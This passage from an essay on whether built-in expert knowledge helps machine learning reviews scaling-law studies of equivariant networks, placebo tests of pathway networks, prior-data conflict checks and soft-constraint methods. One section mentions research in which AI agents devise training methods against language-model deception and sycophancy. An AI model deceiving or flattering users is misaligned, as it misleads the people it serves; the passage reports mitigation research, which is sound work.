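Researchers can test Sutton's third step directly by training models with and without some piece of knowledge at many computing budgets. The loss on test data often follows a power law,

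loss = F / C^γ

where C is the amount of computation and γ is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, with F setting its height and γ its slope. If built-in knowledge only lowers F, it gives the same percentage advantage at every budget. If it raises γ, the advantage grows. If it lowers γ, a general model will eventually catch up and overtake, which is what Sutton predicts.

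Brehmer and colleagues measured this for rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Their task was to predict how between three and ten rigid objects would move as they fell and collided in a simulation. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that had these symmetries built in, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for training. The best fits were

- ordinary: loss = 1.03 / C^0.268
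- equivariant: loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary model's at every budget. By the first formula, the ordinary model would need about 13 times as much computation to match that loss.

The ordinary model has a slightly steeper slope, but the difference is within the margin of error. If the slopes were exact, the two lines would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the computing budget of the largest language models of 2024. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim about budgets so far beyond their own. The ordinary transformer also had some built-in knowledge, since both models ignored the order of their inputs and moved each object as a rigid whole.

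They also varied the amount of data while keeping the amount of computation fixed. With less data, the equivariant model's lead grew, but training the ordinary model on transformed copies of the data (augmentation) closed the gap if the model went through the data thousands of times. When the ordinary model saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead. Augmentation can make up for scarce data, but in this experiment it didn't replace the extra computation an ordinary model needs.

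In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a stronger effect. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Network | How it handles rotations | Exponent γ | Extra computation to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
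| Plain message-passing network | Nothing built in | 0.142 | × 130 |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | × 55 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | × 15 |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features | 0.403 | × 5.6 |

With these exponents, every tenfold increase in computation multiplies eSEN's advantage over the plain network by about 1.8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking when they counted hours on a graphics processor instead of operations, even though equivariant networks tend to use the hardware less efficiently.

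The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so the table can't show that symmetry alone changes the exponent. In a cleaner comparison within eSEN, allowing finer directional features also raised the exponent while the rest of the design stayed the same.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh then tried building in the same knowledge as a soft constraint, by giving the plain network five randomly rotated copies of each molecule and penalizing its errors on them. The exponent for computation didn't change, and each training step took six times as much computation. Wilson's advice to prefer soft constraints therefore didn't help here, where the symmetry holds exactly, although the experiment tested only one kind of penalty.

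### Models that learn the symmetry and keep up

Other recent results suggest that a network can be as accurate without built-in rotational symmetry. Bigi and colleagues scaled their network, PET, to 730 million parameters without building in this symmetry, and it was exactly as accurate as eSEN at identifying stable materials. A smaller version, trained on a collection of molecules in seven groups, had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven and lower force errors in five.

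They didn't leave every symmetry to the data. To decide which ones a model could learn, they estimated how many transformed copies of an example it would need to see, assuming that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström:

- Inversion, which reverses every coordinate: 2 copies.
- Rotations: an atom 4 ångströms from the centre can be anywhere on a sphere, which gives 4π × 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000 copies.
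- Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide: (10/0.1)³, or a million copies.
- Reorderings of 30 neighbouring atoms: 30!, or about 3 × 10³² copies.

A large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms at many angles, so covering 20,000 is feasible. No dataset could cover the reorderings, and PET, like nearly all its rivals, has that symmetry built in. The amount of data that built-in knowledge would replace is a more useful guide than a general rule for or against it.

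*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) extended PET to directional quantities, such as a molecule's dipole moment and the distribution of its electrons. The extended model matched or beat published reference models and needed less computation per prediction.

They also found that building in a true symmetry can do harm. An equivariant network describes directions with a series of increasingly detailed patterns, and the computation required rises so steeply that designers usually cut the series short. In tests on slightly disordered gold crystals, networks with too short a series either couldn't fit the most detailed quantities at all, or fitted the one training structure but often did no better on new structures than predicting zero. The full series solved the problem but required more computation. The smallest PET model was 1.7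 times faster than a full equivariant network of the same size. The physicists' knowledge was correct, but shortening the series to save computation added a false assumption.

### Why the results on symmetry disagree

eSEN has the steepest slope in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's table, and it is also one of the models that PET matched. A weak equivariant opponent therefore can't explain PET's success. The more likely explanation is that the unconstrained networks were different. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a plain message-passing network because ordinary transformers were unstable on their task, while PET has a transformer inside each atom's neighbourhood. The low exponent of 0.142 may partly describe the particular network and not the absence of symmetry.

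Training also differed. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's main experiments, each network trained on every molecule once. Bigi and colleagues trained PET for three times as many passes over the molecular data as eSEN, but each pass took less computation, and they estimate that the total was about the same. A symmetry that reduces the number of training steps can still lose its advantage if each step takes longer.

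The teams also measured success differently. Brehmer and colleagues, like Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, measured how quickly the error falls as the training budget grows, while the PET studies measured the accuracy and speed of the finished model. For a chemist who will run a simulation for billions of steps, the speed of each prediction can easily matter more than the computing power used in training.

PET's approximate symmetry has drawbacks. Bigi and colleagues averaged its predictions over many rotations for the materials benchmark, though this clearly improved only one of the measures. When they let an unstable titanium crystal relax, small errors pushed it into a different structure, while an equivariant model would have kept it in the original one. Abbott and colleagues found a molecule whose predicted spectrum had a match score between 0.80 and 0.99, depending on the molecule's orientation.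 Averaging over orientations didn't bring that spectrum closer to the correct one, so they attribute the error to gaps in the training data.

Each team may also have been better at tuning its own design, since Brehmer's team had designed the equivariant network it tested and PET comes from the laboratory behind both PET studies. None of these experiments found that a correct and complete symmetry stopped a model from improving. A hard constraint that is slightly wrong leaves an error that more computation cannot remove, so the plateau in Sutton's history is easier to explain if the built-in knowledge was only approximately true, as human ideas about chess strategy are.

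### When every answer takes an hour to check

Go and chess programs can check their results almost instantly. *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) argues that general methods have depended on such fast feedback. "FIL" stands for feedback information loop, the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. When a check requires a chemical reaction, cheaper computation doesn't make the reaction finish sooner. A million checks done one after another take 12 days at one second each, 114 years at one hour each and more than 2,700 years at one day each.

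Suppose a fraction p of the candidates that a model proposes would work, and a laboratory has time for M tests. If the candidates are independent, the chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a candidate that works, a laboratory running 100 tests has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. If a chemist's rule of thumb raises the chance per test to 1 in 100, the laboratory's chance rises to about 63%. With 10,000 tests it would almost certainly succeed either way, so the rule is valuable because tests are scarce. But if the rule wrongly excludes every candidate that works, running more tests won't help.

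The 114-year figure assumes one check at a time. A thousand laboratories working in parallel could finish in six weeks, but this would be expensive. Rozanov and colleagues include parallel checks in their formula for M but not in these headline numbers. They also doubt that simulations can replace the slow checks, since a simulator needs its own data and never quite matches reality.

Their experiment used a much shorter delay. Language models wrote programs for graphics processors, and checking such a program takes 2 to 30 minutes. In the baseline, a model received feedback and tried again. In the expert-guided version, the instructions followed the order a human programmer would work in: make the program compile, then make it run, then correct its answers, then make it faster. The guidance raised the share of correct programs from 21% to 33% for the large model GPT-OSS-120B and from 2% to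 12% for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it did little to make the programs faster.

A version of the smaller model with extra training on code got 22% right without the expert's guidance and 23% with it. Rozanov and colleagues take this as support for their view that expert guidance matters most when data are scarce. Sutton could also point out that more training data raised the score by 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for the expert's advice. The case for experts would be stronger if it rested on a task that actually takes weeks to check and for which nobody can collect more examples.

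### Domain-specific biases that nobody wrote down

Language models are the clearest success of general methods, but even they may benefit from inductive biases suited to a subject. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only a network's activation functions. They learned two of these functions from one dataset, using 64 numbers to define each, then froze them and trained a new model with them from scratch.

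Across more than 6,000 small models, tuning the curves to each dataset improved results on all seven datasets of English text, code and mathematics. Curves tuned on ordinary language usually helped with code too. Those tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard curves on language, and most didn't transfer to other kinds of mathematical question. A model trained on all kinds of question together gained 1.3 percentage points from tuned curves, while models trained on a single kind gained between 3.5 and 7.5. Curves tuned on shuffled text worked very poorly, so the original tuning had evidently captured something about the order of the words or symbols, not just how often each occurs.

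The models had at most 120 million parameters, and Teney and colleagues don't know whether much larger ones would benefit too. Their result also gives little support for building in expert knowledge, because the researchers chose which part of the network to adjust but the data determined the curves. Sutton similarly recommends building in methods for finding structure instead of the structure itself.

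### Can AI replace experts' judgement about research?

Experts also decide which ideas are worth trying. Two studies from August 2026 looked at this role in AI safety research, one at coming up with methods to try and the other at judging proposals.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from experienced researchers. They also worked on a test that the agents had not optimized for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results.

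In *TASTE*, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Judging a proposal differs from inventing a method much as chemistry differs from Go. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so their agents could try an idea, see the score and try again. A model that judges a proposal has no such score to learn from, and finding out whether the project works may take months.

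*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that models still trail human researchers at deciding what to try. It compared more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, written by six language models from the literature available in 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The models could match human researchers' tasks and general methods but rarely their concrete plans. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the models' proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models don't seem to have found good directions that people had overlooked.

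## How to find and relax a mistaken assumption

A model with built-in knowledge can beat one without it for reasons unrelated to the knowledge. For example, wiring a network according to biology also removes most of its connections, and a network with fewer weights is less likely to overfit. A model of the same size and shape with scrambled expert content can serve as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. Adly's network with wrongly spaced rotations was a control of this kind.

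### The placebo test for biological wiring

A pathway is a group of genes or proteins that work together in some process, such as repairing DNA. Public databases such as Reactome and KEGG list the members of each pathway. In a pathway network, each input measures one gene and each unit in the next layer stands for one pathway. The layer calculates

output = σ(x(M ⊙ W) + b)

where x holds the gene measurements, W the weights, b a constant for each pathway, and σ is the activation function. M is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies it with W entry by entry. An entry of M is 1 if the database lists that gene in that pathway, so a gene can influence only its own pathways. This is a hard constraint, and a severe one. In *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score*, which models colorectal cancer with 9,749 genes and 1,792 pathways, the mask keeps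 76,925 of 17.5 million possible weights, or 0.44%.

The best-known pathway network is P-NET, which predicts whether a prostate cancer has spread. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* reported that P-NET was more accurate than dense networks, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the biology from that of having fewer weights.

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran the placebo test on 15 published models. They replaced the real connections with random ones and kept the number of connections per unit the same. This removes nearly all the biology. For example, the median pathway in the colorectal network has 25 genes, and 25 genes drawn at random from 9,749 would share an average of only 0.06 genes with it. The table shows the average AUC of five of the models over 20 random splits of the data.

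| Model | Prediction | Real wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASNet | Long or short survival with cancer | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival with cancer | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| P-NET | Spread of prostate cancer | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of a cancer | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 | 0.974 |

Random wiring did significantly better in three of the 15 models, including DeepKEGG, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. The random versions also used settings chosen for the real wiring, which should have put them at a disadvantage. But the noisiest comparisons could have missed a benefit of one or two points from the real wiring.

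If a sparse network with random connections scores as well as one with connections taken from biology, the biological content added nothing measurable to accuracy. To conclude that the sparsity helped, researchers also need a denser network that does worse. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* made both comparisons with genetic data on inflammatory bowel disease. The sparse layer was important for accuracy, but connections from the KEGG pathway database did no better than random ones. One likely reason is that KEGG is incomplete, since only a third of the genes could be linked to any of its pathways.

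The databases don't seem to supply an ideal level of sparsity either. Caranzano and colleagues varied the share of missing connections from 60% to 99% in five models. The level set by the pathways was never significantly better than the best alternative, and was significantly worse in two models.

### Cases where the real content wins

The evidence on P-NET itself conflicts. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team that reproduced P-NET in 2023 found a clear drop in performance with random connections, whereas Caranzano and colleagues found almost none.

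Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues (2026), in *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, predicted four cognitive test scores from blood samples. Shuffling the model's connections raised the squared error for two of the four scores, but the pattern differed for absolute error. The study had only 452 people, and every comparison was tested on the same 136 of them, so the results give modest support for building the biology into the model.

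Other kinds of biological knowledge have larger effects. *VANDAM* (2026) trains DNA models to predict known properties of stretches of sequence as an extra task. In pre-training, the real properties gave an average AUC 4.7 points higher than shuffled ones. In *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025), shuffling the links between drugs, genes and diseases cut a network's score from 0.708 to 0.537. But the shuffled version also did worse than ordinary networks that used no links, so the false links evidently did harm and the drop overstates what the real links contributed. The fairest measure of their benefit is the gap between using the real links and using none.

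The result of a placebo test also depends on what the placebo preserves. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls this choice one of the most consequential in the study. Its weakest control shuffles each feature across genes. Its strictest control swaps labels only between gene pairs that are similar in how strongly their genes are active together and in how many connections those genes have. A model that passes only the weaker test may have learned which genes tend to be active together, but nothing about which gene regulates which.

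### Do pathway networks explain anything?

Among DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, Caranzano and colleagues found 21 with known links to tumours when the wiring was real and 20 when it was random. This result also weakens the case for using pathway networks to learn which pathways matter, which is why researchers often accept one that is no more accurate.

The explanations can also be unstable. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times from different random starting weights. Accuracy hardly changed, but in two layers the published model's top-ranked pathway typically came second. In DTox, another pathway network, the correlation between two runs' importance scores ranged from −0.98 to 0.98.

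They then trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the answer perfectly. All pathways should have been equally important, yet some consistently scored much higher because of their position in the network. Shuffling the patients' labels produced a similar bias, and subtracting the shuffled-label scores from the real ones removed much of it. Across four cancers, the correlations between importance scores fell from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction to −0.02 to 0.47 after it, so the corrected scores reflected each cancer more and the network's wiring less.

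Different weights can produce the same predictions, a problem that averaging and subtraction don't solve. Suppose a gene affects a pathway with weight 2, and the pathway affects the prediction with weight 3. In a linear network, weights of −2 and −3 give the same predictions, but the gene now appears to suppress the pathway. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* tested this with artificial data from a known network. Even with no noise and the correct wiring, a second network could reproduce the outputs perfectly without recovering the true weights or pathway activity.

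### How surprising are the data?

A placebo test requires training at least two models. For a prior in the form of a probability distribution, there is a quicker check. Statisticians speak of prior-data conflict when the data point to values that the prior treats as very unlikely. The usual check, which builds on a 1980 proposal by the statistician George Box, has four steps:

1. Draw a value of the unknown quantity from the expert's prior.
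2. Simulate a dataset of the real size, as if that value were true.
3. Calculate a summary of the simulated data, such as the average.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the simulated summary is at least as surprising as the real one.

In the example of the cardiologist who guesses m for a drug's effect, let k = 10 and s = 10, with ten patients. The prior and the sampling of ten patients each add a variance of 10 to the simulated averages, so their standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5. If the real average is 10 away from m, only 2.5% of the simulated averages are at least that far from m. This is below the usual threshold of 5%, so the statistician would report a conflict.

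*bayprior* (2026) describes software for checking whether experts' prior beliefs conflict with the data. In its worked example of a trial, 18 of 40 patients responded to treatment. Under the experts' prior, there was about a 50% chance of a result at least as surprising as this one, so the check showed no sign of conflict.

A prior can pass the check and still do harm. With ten patients, the break-even rule implies that the cardiologist's guess does harm if it is off by more than about 5.5, but the check detects a conflict only when the patients' average is at least 8.8 from the guess. Because that average varies, even a guess that is off by 10 would fail only about 65% of the time. A vague prior is even harder to catch, because almost any data would be consistent with it.

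The choice of summary determines which assumption is tested. The average is suited to testing the cardiologist's prior because, if s is known, it contains all the information in the patients' results about the drug's effect. Unusually scattered results would instead cast doubt on the assumed s. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) traces this distinction to Evans and Moshonov's 2006 work.

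If there is a conflict, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) suggests a weaker prior. With k = 1, the simulated averages have a standard deviation of 10.5, and 34% of them are at least 10 from m, so the conflict is gone. As calculated earlier, a guess that is off by 10 then slightly improves the estimate. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes specifying a sequence of weaker priors before seeing the data, so the analyst can't tailor the prior to the result.

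### A free path beside the constrained one

Training can correct some mistakes in a pathway network's wiring by shrinking the weights on false connections. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added 100 random connections to a network of signals inside cells. They tried three datasets, each with three strengths of penalty on large weights. In seven of the nine cases, the added connections ended up with smaller weights than those from the original database. Both failures were on the same dataset, with the two weaker penalties. One of those penalties gave the best predictions for that dataset, so someone tuning only for accuracy might have kept the false connections.

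Training can't restore a true connection that the mask leaves out. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, offer a general remedy for hard constraints of this kind. Each layer becomes the sum of a constrained part and a free part, with a heavier penalty on the free part's weights. ("Pathway" here means a route through the network and has nothing to do with genes.)

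Suppose an expert says that the order of two inputs doesn't matter, so their weights must be equal. The relaxed model is

prediction = a(x₁ + x₂) + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

with a penalty of λ(b₁² + b₂²) added to the sum of squared errors. If the true weights are 3 and 2, a fully constrained model can do no better than 2.5 for both. In the relaxed model, a settles near 2.5 and the free part covers the rest, which is 0.5 for the first input and −0.5 for the second. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, b₁ comes out at about 0.5 × n/(n + λ) after n examples. With λ = 10, it is 0.25 after ten examples and 0.495 after 1,000. The expert's symmetry loses influence at the same rate as the cardiologist's guess, whereas the hard version leaves a permanent error floor.

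Finzi and colleagues tested this on simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, the relaxed network did nearly as well as the fully constrained one. When wind broke the symmetry slightly, the relaxed network did better than both the constrained and unconstrained networks. When they built in the wrong symmetry, the constrained network failed and the relaxed one matched the unconstrained network.

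They also relaxed a convolutional network. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where convolution is a good assumption, the relaxed network misclassified 12.6% of images, compared with 12.0% for the convolutional network and 37.6% for an unconstrained one. On a table of wine measurements reshaped into images, where convolution makes no sense, the relaxed network's squared error was 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the convolutional network and 0.66 for the unconstrained one.

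The loss of accuracy is therefore small when the expert was right, but a free layer beside a convolutional filter adds hundreds of thousands of weights, even for a small image. The relaxed model also loses any guarantee that the constraint holds, so it wouldn't suit the engineer with a strict pressure limit. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) treats the penalty on the free part as a way to adjust the model between fully constrained and unconstrained, and calls it "not a free lunch". In the same experiments, data augmentation brought an unconstrained network's accuracy up to the constrained network's but never made its symmetry exact.

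### Learning how far a symmetry extends

Residual pathway priors start from a particular symmetry. A modeller may know only that some rotation is harmless, and not how much. A 6 is still a 6 after a small turn but eventually becomes a 9. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced Augerino, which learns the range from the training data. It rotates each input by a random angle between −θ and θ and adjusts θ along with the network's weights to minimize

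loss = prediction error − λθ²

The second term rewards a wide range. Without it, the loss would not favor a wider θ, because a network can fit upright 6s without tolerating any rotation. The term widens θ until the rotations start to cause errors. In Benton and colleagues' tests, the errors then rose so steeply that the exact value of λ mattered little. To make a prediction, the network averages its outputs over several angles in the learned range.

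In one test, the network had to name a video-game character and say whether it was upright or upside down. Each picture was within 45 degrees of one of those positions, and Augerino learned a range of rotations of about 45 degrees in each direction. In another test, the label was the angle of a face, so any rotation would change the correct answer, and the learned range shrank to almost zero.

Augerino did less well where experts already knew the relevant symmetries. When predicting two molecular energies from the QM9 dataset, it clearly beat training without augmentation, but its errors were 5% to 13% higher than with the rotations and shifts that a chemist would choose. The modeller also still decides which kinds of transformation Augerino searches over, so it can't find a symmetry outside that set.

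Later work found Augerino less robust than the first tests suggested. In *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022), it had difficulty with digits that were only partly rotated, and its results depended on λ and on how the range was written. If the adjustable number is 1/θ, a reward for making that number larger narrows the range instead of widening it. The paper's own method needs no separate reward, and it learned the correct rotations with either way of writing the range.

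### Mistakes that the labels share

All these methods let the data override an assumption, which is a mistake when the data are misleading. For example, if a relaxed model were trained on enough of the pneumonia records described earlier, its predictions would contradict a doctor's correct belief that asthma is dangerous.

An error is harder to find when the experts and the labels share it, because the two don't conflict. Suppose a team builds radiologists' mistaken belief about a harmless mark into a network and also has radiologists label the scans. The built-in rule will beat a scrambled version because it predicts the labels. The labels will fit the radiologists' prior, and an unconstrained path alongside the rule will learn no correction. As with other kinds of label bias, the team needs outside evidence, such as biopsies, to expose the mistake.
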